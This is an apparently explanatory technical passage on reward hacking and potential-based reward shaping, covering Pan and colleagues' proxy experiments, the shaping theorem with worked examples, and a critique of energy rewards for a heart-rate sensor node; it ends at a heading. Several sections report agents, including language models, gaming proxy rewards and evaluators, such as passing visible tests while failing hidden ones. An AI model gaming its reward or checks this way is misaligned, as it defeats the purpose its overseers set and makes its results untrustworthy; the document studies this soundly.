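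Restricting the agent to policies within a fixed margin of the best proxy return, or to nearly deterministic policies, does not rule out reward hacking, because small changes in policy are still possible. Restricting it to a finite list of policies does help, because there is then always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. Potential-based shaping is also safe, because it leaves the order of the policies unchanged.

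Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, however small the difference and however unlikely the agent is to find either policy. A reward for clean dishes is hackable simply because a dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty. For a device rewarded for saving energy, the theorem implies that some energy-saving change makes it worse at its job, unless the reward ranks all policies in the same order as their performance on the job. Experiments are needed to find out whether training leads to that change.

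### Do more capable agents exploit a proxy more?

Pan and colleagues tested nine proxies in four simulations: the traffic and Riverraid tasks, controlling an epidemic, and dosing insulin for a patient with diabetes. They trained agents on each proxy with networks of different sizes, then measured the true reward. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many adjustable parameters as the smallest. For five of the nine proxies, agents with larger networks tended to score higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. In four of these five, the true reward fell sharply at a certain network size, as it did when the cars stopped merging, so the drop was hard to predict from the results of smaller networks.

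Training length mattered as well as network size. In Riverraid, one proxy penalised jerky movement too lightly. Larger networks did no harm there, but longer training did, after an initial period in which the proxy and the true reward rose together. The two rewards were positively correlated in most of the cases where the agents went wrong, so a designer cannot rule out unintended behaviour by checking early on that they move together.

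Two of the five failures are easier to dispute than the traffic results because they depend on what one counts as the true reward. In the epidemic task, the larger networks kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low by acting early. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because the true reward also included the political damage from imposing restrictions before the public could see the danger. In the insulin task, the larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk further but used so much insulin that treatment cost more, though many patients would choose it anyway.

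Pan and colleagues sorted their proxies into three types, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) still uses the scheme. A proxy may contain the right quantities with the wrong weights, replace one quantity with another, or measure the right quantity in only part of the system. Wrong weights did harm in one of four cases, and replacing a quantity did harm in three of four. The only proxy of the third type, which measured speed only near the merge, also did harm. Nine cases are too few for a general rule, but they suggest that giving energy use the wrong weight is less risky than rewarding the battery level instead of the work.

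More recent studies mostly concern language models. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a threshold like those in Pan and colleagues' simulations. In one test environment, models visibly hacked the reward only when they were above a certain size and could both predict what the automatic evaluator would accept and work out how to exploit it. In three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the versions trained to follow instructions were better at this. Llama 3's score, for example, rose from 0.65 to 0.82. The same models did not always use this ability, apparently because their safety training partly suppressed it.

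*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, hypothesises that reward hacking is inevitable when a system is optimised hard against a proxy that compresses a complicated aim into a simple signal. *SpecBench* (2026), from the following month, shows that greater ability can also narrow the gap between proxy and aim. It had coding agents write programs to a specification and checked them with one set of visible tests and another set of hidden ones. Strong and weak models alike passed nearly all the visible tests. The weak models did much worse on the hidden tests, and the gap between scores on the two sets shrank as the models' general ability rose, though it never disappeared.

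The two sets of results are compatible because the proxies differ in which behaviour earns the most reward. A program that fully meets its specification also passes the visible tests, so a more capable model can do the whole job without losing any reward. The weaker models resemble the delivery robot that never learned to deliver. On the simulated highway, merging lowers the average speed, so an agent has to give up reward to do what the designer wanted. The larger networks were better at avoiding that loss.

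## When does a shaping reward leave the best behaviour unchanged?

A shaping reward leaves the best policy unchanged if the agent gives back, sooner or later, whatever it earned along the way. The cyclist that rode in circles never had to do this, so every lap made a profit. Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of reward that removes the profit. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and the shaping reward for a step from s to s′ is

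F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

with the same discount factor γ as in the return. The designer can calculate the score from anything in the state, such as the distance to the goal, the number of subgoals completed or the charge in a battery. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that the best policies under R + F are exactly the best policies under R, however badly the designer chooses Φ.

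### The proof

Suppose the agent starts in state s₀ and passes through s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. The shaping reward adds this to its return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Multiplying out the brackets gives

−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

Every state after the first appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. The discount is the same both times, so the two terms cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After n steps, only the two ends remain:

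γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed limits, the first term shrinks towards zero as n grows. The agent is left with −Φ(s₀), which depends on where it started but not on anything it did. If V(s) is the expected return of a policy from state s without shaping, and V′(s) its expected return with shaping, then for every policy

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

From a given state, all policies lose the same amount of return, so their order and the margins between them stay the same. A policy that falls 1 point short of the best with shaping also falls 1 point short without it.

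*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives the proof in this form and compares it with potential energy in physics. A hiker who returns to the starting point has gained no net height, whatever the route. The discount factor complicates the comparison a little, as a numerical example shows.

### A lap with numbers

Suppose a cyclist rides round a ring of four points with potentials 2, 4, 6 and 4, starting at the first, with γ = 0.9. The table compares potential-based shaping with a bonus that rewards every rise in potential but does not penalise falls.

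| Step | Potential-based reward | Bonus for progress only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6 | 2 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4 | 2 |
| 6 to 4 | 0.9 × 4 − 6 = −2.4 | 0 |
| 4 to 2 | 0.9 × 2 − 4 = −2.2 | 0 |
| One lap, discounted | −0.69 | 3.80 |
| Circling for ever | −2.00 | 11.05 |

If a goal worth 5 points, with potential 0, lies one step beyond the point with potential 6, the cyclist can reach it on the third step. With the progress bonus, riding there is worth 3.8 + 0.81 × 5 = 7.85 points, which is less than circling for ever earns. With potential-based shaping, the trip to the goal earns 1.6 + 0.9 × 1.4 − 0.81 × 6 = −2 points of shaping reward, the same as circling. The 5 points for the goal, worth 4.05 after discounting, therefore make riding to the goal better than circling, as they would without any shaping.

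The first two steps of the lap still earn positive rewards. Bahrpeyma explains that single steps in a loop can earn large shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its total by looping. This corrects the common claim that a loop generates no shaping reward.

### Can any other reward be safe?

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Any added reward of another form may change the best policy, unless the designer knows something more about the environment. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is harmless, of course, since it changes only the unit.)

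If F is not potential-based, there are two endless routes from the same starting state along which F adds up to different totals, say 5 points on the first and 3 on the second. Suppose the agent has to choose between them in a task where the second earns 1 point more task reward. Adding F puts the first ahead by 1 point, so the agent takes the wrong route. The designer may have a different task in mind, but nobody can rule this one out without knowing the environment.

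Jenner and colleagues showed that the converse still holds when the designer knows that certain moves are impossible, such as walking through a particular wall. They need only assume that wherever two different next states are possible, the agent might be able to choose between them, since rewards can't affect its behaviour if it has no choice.

The converse shows only that potential-based shaping is the only form that is safe for every environment. Bahrpeyma therefore rejects the claim, sometimes made, that all useful shaping must be potential-based. A bonus of 0.1 points doesn't change which policy is best if the best policy leads all others by 10 points, but the designer has to know the size of that lead. An agent can collect a one-off bonus for passing a milestone only once, yet *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that the bonus can still change which route the agent prefers.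 For example, an agent with 2 points to gain at a milestone will accept a detour that loses it 1.

### Distances and flags

Ng, Harada and Russell tried the method on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step cost 1 point, with no discounting, and each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. An agent heading for the goal therefore gains about 0.8 cells per step. From this they estimated the return from each cell as

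Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal) / 0.8

where the distance counts horizontal and vertical moves. On a grid of 10 by 10 cells, the starting corner has a potential of −22.5. A step towards the goal raises the potential by 1.25, so after the cost of the step the agent earns 0.25 points, while a step in the wrong direction loses 2.25. The agent can tell the two apart at once, without waiting to reach the goal.

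They compared unshaped learning with shaping by Φ₀ and by half of Φ₀, a much poorer estimate of the return. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) reports that they concluded shaping can be useful even when the potential is far from the true values. However, this grid had no walls, so the distance never pointed the agent in the wrong direction.

In a second task, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was

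Φ₀(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t

where n is the number of flags already collected and t a rough estimate of the number of steps to the goal. The formula divides the task into five equal stretches and assumes that the agent is halfway through the current one. If t is 40, each flag raises the potential by 8, so the agent earns 8 points on picking it up. This looks like an ordinary subgoal bonus, but the agent pays it back through the potential of the states that follow. The state has to record which flags the agent has collected, since otherwise the designer could not calculate n.

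### A different starting point for the same learner

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explained what this kind of shaping does to a Q-learning agent. Take two learners with the same step size. The first receives the shaping reward and starts with a table full of zeros. The second receives no shaping reward, but every entry for state s starts at Φ(s). Now let both experience the same step, from a state with potential 4 to one with potential 6, with no task reward and γ = 0.9. The first learner finds a difference of

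0 + (0.9 × 6 − 4) + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1.4

between its new estimate and its old one, and the second finds

0 + 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4.

Both therefore correct their entries by the same amount. Wiewiora proved by induction that this remains true after any number of steps, so the two tables always differ by exactly Φ(s). Because this difference is the same for every action in a state, the two learners behave identically throughout if they choose actions by comparing their entries. This includes agents that pick the best action most of the time and a random one otherwise.

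Potential-based shaping can speed up or slow down learning at first, but experience eventually corrects for either effect. Wiewiora concluded that a designer who stores value estimates in a table can set their starting values to the potentials instead of changing the reward. He also warned that starting values matter a great deal. In tasks with a distant goal, values that are too low can make the time needed to find it grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the environment contains no randomness, values that are too high avoid this problem, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated, so the agent lowers that estimate and tries the others.

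The ideal potential, Φ, is the best return obtainable from each state. With this potential, the best action in every state has a shaped value of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. Laud and DeJong call this a reward horizon of 1. In practice, Φ can only be an estimate of these returns.

The equivalence holds when the learner stores its values in a table. A neural network has no separate entry for each state, and Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the result carries over. Wiewiora suggested that shaping might be more useful with neural networks, since a designer can add any function of the state to the reward, even one that the network could not easily be initialised to.

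### What happens when the attempt ends?

The proof relies on the last term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), shrinking to zero, but many tasks end after a few steps. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the agent receives a state's potential on arrival and gives it back on the next step, so it never gives back the potential of the final state.

Suppose a maze has two exits, both ten steps away. The first gives a reward of 5 points and has a potential of 0, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 20. With γ = 0.99, leaving by the first exit is worth about 4.6 points and leaving by the second about 18.1, because the agent keeps the exit's potential. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) points out that this leftover term depends on the agent's choices, which affect where it ends up. The usual remedy, which Grześ proposed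 in 2017, is to set the potential of every final state to zero.

Training programs also end attempts after a fixed number of steps, wherever the agent is. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) shows that the policy with the highest shaped return may then not be the best one. The size of the error depends on the step limit, because the final state's potential is discounted at every step. With γ = 0.99, the shaped return includes 90% of that potential after 10 steps, 37% after 100 and about 4% after 324, the limit that Khabibullaev and Dandekar used.

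Setting the final potential to zero has a drawback when only the goal earns a task reward, because every attempt that ends elsewhere then has the same return, however close the agent came to the goal. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes this and proposes a method that does not set the final potential to zero.

Setting the potential to zero at the end of an attempt can also reward a fatal step. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents to cross a small grid divided by a line of lava with one gap. Stepping into the lava ended the attempt with no task reward. They used minus the distance to the goal as the potential, scaled so that it was −1 at the start. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava raises the potential from about −0.5 to 0 and earns about 0.5 points, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over the whole attempt, an agent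 that dies collects no more shaping reward than one that reaches the goal, so dying is never the best policy. But an agent that has never reached the goal cannot have learned this. Agents shaped by straight-line distance died in the lava more than twice as often early in training.

A positive potential reverses the problem, because the agent loses that potential when it enters the goal. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) kept every potential below 0.9 when reaching the goal was worth 1 point, so that the last step always earned at least 0.1.

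### Changing potentials, advice about actions and several objectives

A designer may want to improve the potential while the agent is learning. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this leaves the best behaviour unchanged if the program subtracts the same number when the agent leaves a state as it added when the agent arrived. Suppose a state scores 4 when the agent arrives and an update then raises the score to 7. If the program subtracts 7 on departure, the agent loses 3 points for a reason unrelated to the task. The potentials must also stay within fixed limits, and the potential at the end of an attempt must not depend on the last action.

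Many algorithms store old steps and learn from them again, which makes the rule easy to break. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two cases. If the program recalculates only the arrival score of a stored step, the terms don't cancel and the guarantee no longer holds. If it recalculates both scores with the current potential, the reward is potential-based again, but it changes at every update, so the learner has to keep adjusting.

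Advice often concerns actions rather than states ("turn left at the junction"). In 2003 Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the potential to pairs of states and actions. The agent learns Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), so the amount subtracted depends on the action. Suppose turning left is worth 10 points and turning right 9, and the designer gives left a potential of 5 and right 0. The learned values are 5 for left and 9 for right, so an agent that picked the higher value would turn right. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the agent has to add the potential back before choosing an action.

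Researchers later looked for a way to turn any advice into potentials of this kind automatically. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Behboudian and colleagues then showed that one such method can still change the best policy. They proposed gradually reducing the shaping reward to zero, so that by the end of training the agent learns from the task reward alone.

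The theorem also extends to tasks with several objectives, such as taking many readings and using little energy. Such a task usually has a Pareto front rather than a single best policy. The front is the set of results that no policy can improve on one objective without doing worse on another. Mannion, Devlin, Mason and colleagues (2017), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the front unchanged, for one agent or several. This is because, as before, shaping changes every policy's return on a given objective by the same amount, so a policy that was better on both objectives is still better on both. The designer still has to decide how many readings a unit of energy is worth.

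### What the theorem does not promise

Shaping of this form cannot repair a faulty task reward, because the behaviour that is best under R stays best even when the designer did not intend it. On Pan and colleagues' simulated highway, adding any potential to the reward for average speed would leave stopping on the ramp as advantageous as before. The same applies to the delivery robot with too heavy an energy penalty.

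The guarantee also doesn't cover how fast the agent will learn. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) state in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* that a bad potential can slow learning without limit by sending the agent to unproductive parts of the environment. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two potentials in their lava grid, where the agents saw only a small square around themselves. One used straight-line distance and the other used the length of the shortest path around the lava. They trained each kind of agent ten times with PPO. The shortest-path potential clearly sped up learning, although the weakest of the comparisons only just reached statistical significance. Straight-line distance gave no detectable benefit over no shaping at all. In 20 further runs with a bonus for progress only, no agent learned the task.

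Even the better potential was unreliable. In a similar grid with a wall instead of lava, some agents with the smallest field of view got stuck in loops and never learned, although looping earned them nothing in the long run. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected a side effect of discounting. When all potentials are negative, an agent that stands still at potential −1 earns 0.99 × (−1) − (−1) = 0.01 points per step. They added a constant to every potential so that an agent standing still would lose points instead. The loops persisted, so this effect alone cannot explain them.

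A nearly perfect potential does not guarantee success either. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an experiment with a trading game that has a known mathematical solution, so the researchers could calculate the ideal potential. They trained five PPO agents with it and five without. The shaped agents earned 1.57 more on average, but the 95% interval ran from −5.00 to 8.14, so the shaping may have helped, hurt or had no effect. It also made the reward vary about 75% more from step to step. Five runs per version are too few to rule out a useful gain, but in theory the shaped agents had to look only one step ahead, so the gain should have been easy to detect.

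### Why PPO may cancel the shaping

Part of the explanation may lie in how PPO judges actions. Alongside the policy, it trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the return from each state. An action counts as good if its outcome exceeds the critic's estimate. For a single step without shaping, the excess is

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V is now the critic's estimate. Khabibullaev and Dandekar consider what happens once the critic has learned the shaped values, V − Φ. The excess becomes

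r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)]

and all the potentials cancel, which leaves the same expression as without shaping. The potential can therefore guide the policy only while the critic has not yet learned it. This fits Wiewiora's result, in which shaping amounts to a different set of starting estimates.

PPO usually also combines rewards over many steps before it uses the critic's estimate. Over n steps, the shaping rewards add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), because the potentials of the states in between cancel. The term −Φ(s₀) is the same for every action available at the start, so only the potential of the last state can help tell good actions from bad. If the program adds up rewards until the attempt ends, where the potential is zero, the last state's term disappears too.

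The cancellation is exact only under conditions that practical programs rarely meet. Many, including Khabibullaev and Dandekar's, rescale the rewards during training. Their critic's input also covered only the agent's surroundings, while the potential depended on the agent's position in the whole grid. The critic therefore could not learn the potential perfectly, which may be one reason the shortest-path potential helped their agents.

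### A running humanoid

Most early experiments used grids or other small problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on a simulated humanoid robot with ten controllable leg joints. The basic reward was for running and turning at the commanded speeds, with small penalties for jerky movement and high torque. Three shaping terms rewarded an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres and well-aligned legs. The researchers trained the robot with PPO ten times with these terms added directly at every step, ten times with them added as potentials, and ten times without them. They compared the results by the basic reward alone.

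All three groups learned to run about equally well. The potential-based version learned slightly faster and ended slightly higher, but Jeon and colleagues call the improvement marginal. The groups differed more in consistency. The variance between the ten runs was 0.946 with potentials, 1.905 with direct rewards and 2.025 with no shaping.

The potentials also interfered less with how the robot ran. Robots with the direct reward ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the reward's target. Robots with the same preference expressed as a potential ran at 0.639 metres and earned more of the basic reward. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its normal value, the potential-based version changed far less than the direct one. A heavy direct reward for an upright torso was especially harmful, because a running body naturally leans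 and sways.

Some of this robustness may come from the small size of the shaping reward. The controller acted 100 times a second, and a body's height hardly changes in a hundredth of a second, so even a tenfold weight on the change produces a small reward. Jeon and colleagues note that the length of the time step affects the size of the potential-based terms.

Their version did not meet the conditions of the theorem. Training was unstable with the discount factor in the shaping reward, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) and kept γ = 0.99 for the return. The terms then no longer cancel completely, and the robot keeps about 0.01Φ for each step, a hundredth of what the direct reward would give at the same weight. This creates a small bias towards the designer's preferred posture, which grows in proportion to the weight. With the discount factor, a robot in perfect posture (Φ = 1) would have lost 0.01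 points at every step, while one with Φ = 0 would have lost nothing. This difference cancels out over a whole run, but it can mislead a learner that judges actions over short stretches.

### Potentials from language models

Researchers have begun to use language models to supply the potential. This is attractive because, by the theorem, a wrong potential does not change which policy is best. Language models can also write the whole reward as code, but the best policy is then guaranteed to stay the same only if the reward has the potential-based form. The rewards in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* do not have this form.

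Müller and Kudenko showed an image-interpreting model pairs of pictures from a simulated robot's training, described the goal, and asked which picture was closer to success. They trained a scoring network on the answers and used its scores as potentials. Whenever the network improved, the program recalculated all the stored shaping rewards with the new scores. A small model was good enough, although its answers were less accurate. They report faster learning on two sets of simulated robot tasks and a link between the accuracy of the answers and the size of the gain.

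Hounwanou and colleagues asked a language model to rate progress towards the current subgoal on a scale from 0 to 1. They checked the theorem on a task with three states, in which the agent can move forward to a final reward or stay put for a small penalty. The best policy stayed the same under four different potentials, one with values up to 20 times the size of the reward. However, their figures imply that the final state kept its potential in at least one of these tests. A potential of −10 there and 0 elsewhere would have made staying put for ever the better choice, worth −1 point against −7.2 for moving forward.

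Their training algorithm has a similar flaw. When the agent completes a subgoal, the program adds the old subgoal's score on arrival and subtracts the new one's score on departure. The two scores differ, so they do not cancel, and the agent keeps a bonus at each change of subgoal. Under Devlin and Kudenko's rule, the program would use the new subgoal's score both times. Hounwanou and colleagues had switched the shaping off, so the flaw did not affect the agents they trained. With shaping on, two calls to the language model at every step would have made training take weeks on their computers.

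## What happens when a sensor node is rewarded for using little energy?

Few designers of sensor nodes use potential-based shaping, and those who write a reward formula by hand seldom report how other formulas would have performed. *Design and Comparison of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Energy Management* (Rioual, Le Moullec and colleagues, 2021) compares five formulas on the same simulated node, including one that rewards only saving charge. The experiment was first described in a conference paper, *Reward function evaluation in a reinforcement learning approach for energy management* (2019).

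### A heart-rate monitor with five settings

The node sits on the wearer's chest. It measures heart rate for ten seconds with an optical sensor, sends the data to a smartphone by Bluetooth, and sleeps until the next reading. Its battery holds 100 milliampere-hours (mAh), enough to supply a current of 1 milliampere (mA) for 100 hours. A small harvester adds energy from the wearer's movements.

The agent has five actions, which differ in processor speed and in the time between readings. The first four columns of the table below come from Rioual and colleagues. The last two follow from those four and leave out harvested energy.

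| Action | Processor speed | Time between readings | Average current | Readings per week | Charge used per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 MHz | 1 minute | 0.6278 mA | 10,080 | 105.5 mAh |
| 2 | 4 MHz | 1 minute | 0.4873 mA | 10,080 | 81.9 mAh |
| 3 | 4 MHz | 5 minutes | 0.2292 mA | 2,016 | 38.5 mAh |
| 4 | 4 MHz | 20 minutes | 0.2044 mA | 504 | 34.3 mAh |
| 5 | 1 MHz | 60 minutes | 0.1926 mA | 168 | 32.4 mAh |

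(Elsewhere the paper gives ten minutes as the shortest time between readings. The calculations here follow its table of actions.)

Taking a reading every hour instead of every five minutes removes eleven out of twelve readings but reduces the current by only 16%, mostly because the heart-rate sensor draws 0.12 mA even in sleep mode.

The state consists only of the wearer's activity, which the node infers from the main frequency of the body's motion. It classifies more than 2 movements per second as running, between 1 and 2 as walking, and anything else as relaxing. The harvester supplies 678.3 microwatts during running, 180.3 during walking and 2.4 during relaxing. At 3.7 volts, a typical voltage for a small lithium battery, running yields about 0.18 mA, slightly less than the node's lowest-power action uses.

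Rioual and colleagues simulated one week. The activity changed every 30 minutes and the agent chose an action every 20 minutes, for a total of 504 decisions. They wanted the node to use more energy when it harvested more, and to run unattended for the week.

### Five formulas and five results

In the formulas below, B is the battery's charge after the step, and ΔB is the change in charge during the step, which is negative when the node uses more energy than it harvests. The measurement rate f is the shortest time between readings divided by the chosen time, so it is 1 for a reading every minute and 1/60 for a reading every hour. M is the frequency of the wearer's motion, rescaled to a standard range.

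| Reward | Formula | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.3f + 0.7ΔB | Consumption rises with activity |
| R2 | 0.3f + 0.7B/capacity | Consumption rises with activity, but stays below R1's during walking and running |
| R3 | ΔB | Low consumption, the same in every activity |
| R4 | f × B | Consumption falls from rest to walking, then rises for running |
| R5 | cos[(M − ΔB)/2] | Consumption rises with activity |

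The weights 0.3 and 0.7 come from a parameter β, which Rioual and colleagues set to 0.3 because they cared more about energy than about frequent readings. They also limited every reward to between −1 and 1 to keep the agent's estimates from diverging. The agent used Q-learning with a table.

The node lasted the week with each of the five rewards. Rioual and colleagues preferred R1 and R2 because a designer can adjust β to suit the application, but they found it hard to choose the right value. R5 needs no such adjustment, which also makes it harder to adapt to other uses. They judged R3 and R4 unsuitable.

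None of the five reward functions has a separate task reward, so all are composite rewards. Rioual and colleagues judged them by whether the node's energy consumption followed the energy it harvested. That standard doesn't measure whether the heart-rate data are good either, because it covers how the node should spend its energy without specifying what the readings are for.

### What the saved charge costs

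The agent trained with R3 finished the week with more than 75% of its charge. Rioual and colleagues had deliberately left performance out of this formula to find the setting that used the least energy, so the agent did what it was rewarded for. But saving energy without regard to performance is a poor way to run a heart-rate monitor.

Suppose the battery starts full and the harvester contributes nothing. Taking a reading every minute at 4 MHz uses 81.9 mAh over the week and leaves 18.1 mAh. The action that uses the least energy leaves 67.6 mAh. A designer who chooses that action gives up 9,912 of 10,080 readings to keep an extra 49.5 mAh in a battery that would have lasted the week anyway. If the wearer then puts the node on a charger, the extra 49.5 mAh has served no purpose.

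Saving energy matters more when the wearer cannot recharge the sensor for a long time. Without energy harvesting, the battery would last about eight and a half days with a reading every minute, 18 days with one every five minutes, and almost 22 days with one every hour. The five-minute setting would provide twelve times as much data per day as the hourly one, but R3 still ranks the hourly setting higher because it rewards even the smallest energy saving and gives no credit for readings.

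We can also estimate how active the simulated wearer was from the reported final charge. Without harvesting, a node that always took the lowest-energy action would end at 67.6%, so the harvester must have supplied at least 7.4 mAh for the battery to finish above 75%. At 3.7 volts and without losses, that is an average of 162 microwatts over the week, which a wearer would produce by running for nearly six hours a day and otherwise resting. If the wearer ran for one hour a day and walked for two, the harvester would collect only about 2 mAh in the week. R3's agent would then end at about 70%, and a node that took a reading every minute at about 20%.

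The harvest figures come from *Movers and Shakers* (2013), a study of how much energy people's movements can supply to small devices. It found that the power varies greatly during motion and depends on the person's build. Rioual and colleagues used one fixed figure for each activity, so their agent never encountered this variation. This simplification matters little for R3, whose agent saves charge whatever the harvest, but a node that relies on harvested energy to take its readings could behave differently on a real chest.

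### Why a reward for battery change favours a full battery

R3 looks like potential-based shaping with the battery's charge as the potential, except that it lacks the factor γ before the new charge.

To see what the missing factor does, write out R3's return from a starting charge B(0):

[B(1) − B(0)] + γ[B(2) − B(1)] + γ²[B(3) − B(2)] + …

The charge B(1) appears twice, once as +B(1) in the first bracket and once as −γB(1) in the second. These do not cancel. They leave (1 − γ)B(1). In the same way, B(2) leaves γ(1 − γ)B(2), and so on for every later step. The whole return is therefore

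−B(0) + (1 − γ)[B(1) + γB(2) + γ²B(3) + …]

The agent cannot change B(0). The rest is a weighted average of the charge at all future steps, since the weights (1 − γ), γ(1 − γ), γ²(1 − γ) and so on add up to 1. To maximise R3's return, the agent must keep this average as high as it can, which it can do only by consuming as little as possible from the first step on.

Suppose γ is 0.8, the value that Rioual and colleagues give for a later experiment, and the agent uses 1 mAh on extra readings in its first step. Under R3 it loses 1 point and never gets it back. With the factor γ in place, it loses 0.8 points at once. At every later step, though, the subtracted old charge is also 1 mAh lower, so the agent earns 0.2 points more than it would have with the fuller battery. After discounting, these gains are 0.16, 0.128, 0.1024 and so on, which add up to 0.8 and cancel the initial loss.

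When γ is in the right place, the sum of the battery term telescopes, so the term doesn't change which policy is best. On its own, it would give the agent no reason to prefer one policy over another, so the designer has to add a task reward, say 1 point per reading. The best policy is then the one that collects the most readings, with later readings discounted. The agent still has a reason to look after the battery, because a dead node takes no readings.

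The designer would also have to include the battery's charge in the state. Rioual and colleagues' agent observed only the wearer's activity, and the same choice during the same activity would earn a different shaping reward on a full battery than on a half-empty one. These differences still cancel over a whole run, but they would appear as noise in a table with one row per activity.

Removing the discount does not fix the problem. With γ = 1, R3 does have the potential-based form, and its rewards over a week add up to the final charge minus the starting charge. Like the agent that left the maze with the exit's potential, this agent is rewarded for the charge left in the battery on the last day, unless the designer sets the final potential to zero.

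### Should the node measure more while the wearer runs?

R3's result follows from its formula, but R1's reported success is harder to explain because its formula, as printed, gives the agent no incentive to adapt to the wearer's activity.

The table below gives R1 for each action over one 20-minute step, excluding harvested energy. The change in charge is measured in mAh in the second column and rescaled in the third so that the largest consumption counts as 1. The paper does not specify which unit the program used, and the choice changes the result.

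| Action | R1, charge in mAh | R1, charge rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (every minute, 32 MHz) | 0.154 | −0.400 |
| 2 (every minute, 4 MHz) | 0.186 | −0.243 |
| 3 (every 5 minutes) | 0.007 | −0.196 |
| 4 (every 20 minutes) | −0.033 | −0.213 |
| 5 (every hour) | −0.040 | −0.210 |

In the first unit, the best action is a reading every minute at 4 MHz, and in the second it is a reading every five minutes. When the wearer runs, the harvester supplies about 0.061 mAh in 20 minutes, which adds 0.043 points to every entry in the first column of rewards. At rest it adds almost nothing. The order of the actions stays the same in both cases. The agent also cannot gain by planning ahead, since the wearer will run or rest whatever the node does. The best action should therefore be the same in all three activities.

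A battery that is neither full nor empty can store what the harvester supplies, so energy harvested during a run is almost as useful an hour later. Charging loses a little energy, which slightly favours using it at once. Measuring more during exercise makes sense if readings taken then are more useful, for example because the heart rate changes faster, but R1 gives every reading the same value.

The argument also applies to R2, which rewards the level of charge instead of the change in charge. The derivation above shows that the two are nearly equivalent. If both formulas measure charge as a share of capacity, R2 is equivalent to R1 with the energy term multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), or 5 when γ is 0.8. This larger weight on energy is consistent with the lower consumption that Rioual and colleagues report for R2. But the harvest again adds the same amount to every action's return, so it gives no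 reason to prefer one action at rest and another during a run.

All this is a reading of the published equations, and the program may have differed from them. Several explanations are possible:

- **A full battery.** When the battery can take no more charge, harvested energy is lost unless the node uses it at once, and extra readings during a run are free. This could only have mattered near the beginning of the week, since the node used more than it harvested.
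- **Clipping.** Cutting off the whole reward at −1 and 1 can make two actions look equal but cannot put a worse action ahead of a better one. Cutting off the energy term before adding it to the rest could. If the harvest during a run pushed that term to its upper limit for several actions, the agent would lose nothing by choosing the one with the most readings.
- **Normalisation.** If the program divided consumption by the energy harvested in the same step, energy would count for less during a run, and consumption would rise with activity as reported.
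- **Unfinished learning.** The agent may have settled on different actions in different activities by accident.

The agent had little opportunity to explore, although 504 decisions should be enough to fill its table of 15 entries, one for each action in each activity. Rioual and colleagues tied the rate of random choices to the number of states the agent had not yet visited, and there were only three states. Once the wearer had rested, walked and run, which could happen within little more than an hour, random choices fell to their minimum rate for the rest of the week.

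Suppose the table starts at zero. If the first action the agent tries in an activity earns a positive reward, that action's entry rises above the others, and the agent repeats it until a random choice reveals a better one. Under R2 every reward is positive, and under R1 many are if the charge is in mAh. Under R3 nearly every step drains the battery and earns a negative reward, so any action the agent has tried looks worse than the ones it hasn't, and it soon tries all five actions in every activity. This is Wiewiora's point about starting values, and it makes R3's result the most trustworthy of the five results, since the formula and the likely course of learning both lead to the action that uses the least energy.

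Chance alone does not explain the results for R1 and R2 together very well. If the average consumption in the three activities came out in random order, it would rise from rest to walking to running one time in six with one formula, and about one time in 36 with both. A difference between the program and the printed equations therefore seems more likely, though repeated runs would be a better test than this calculation. Rioual and colleagues describe one simulated week for each reward and give no figures for the variation between runs.

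### The product and the cosine

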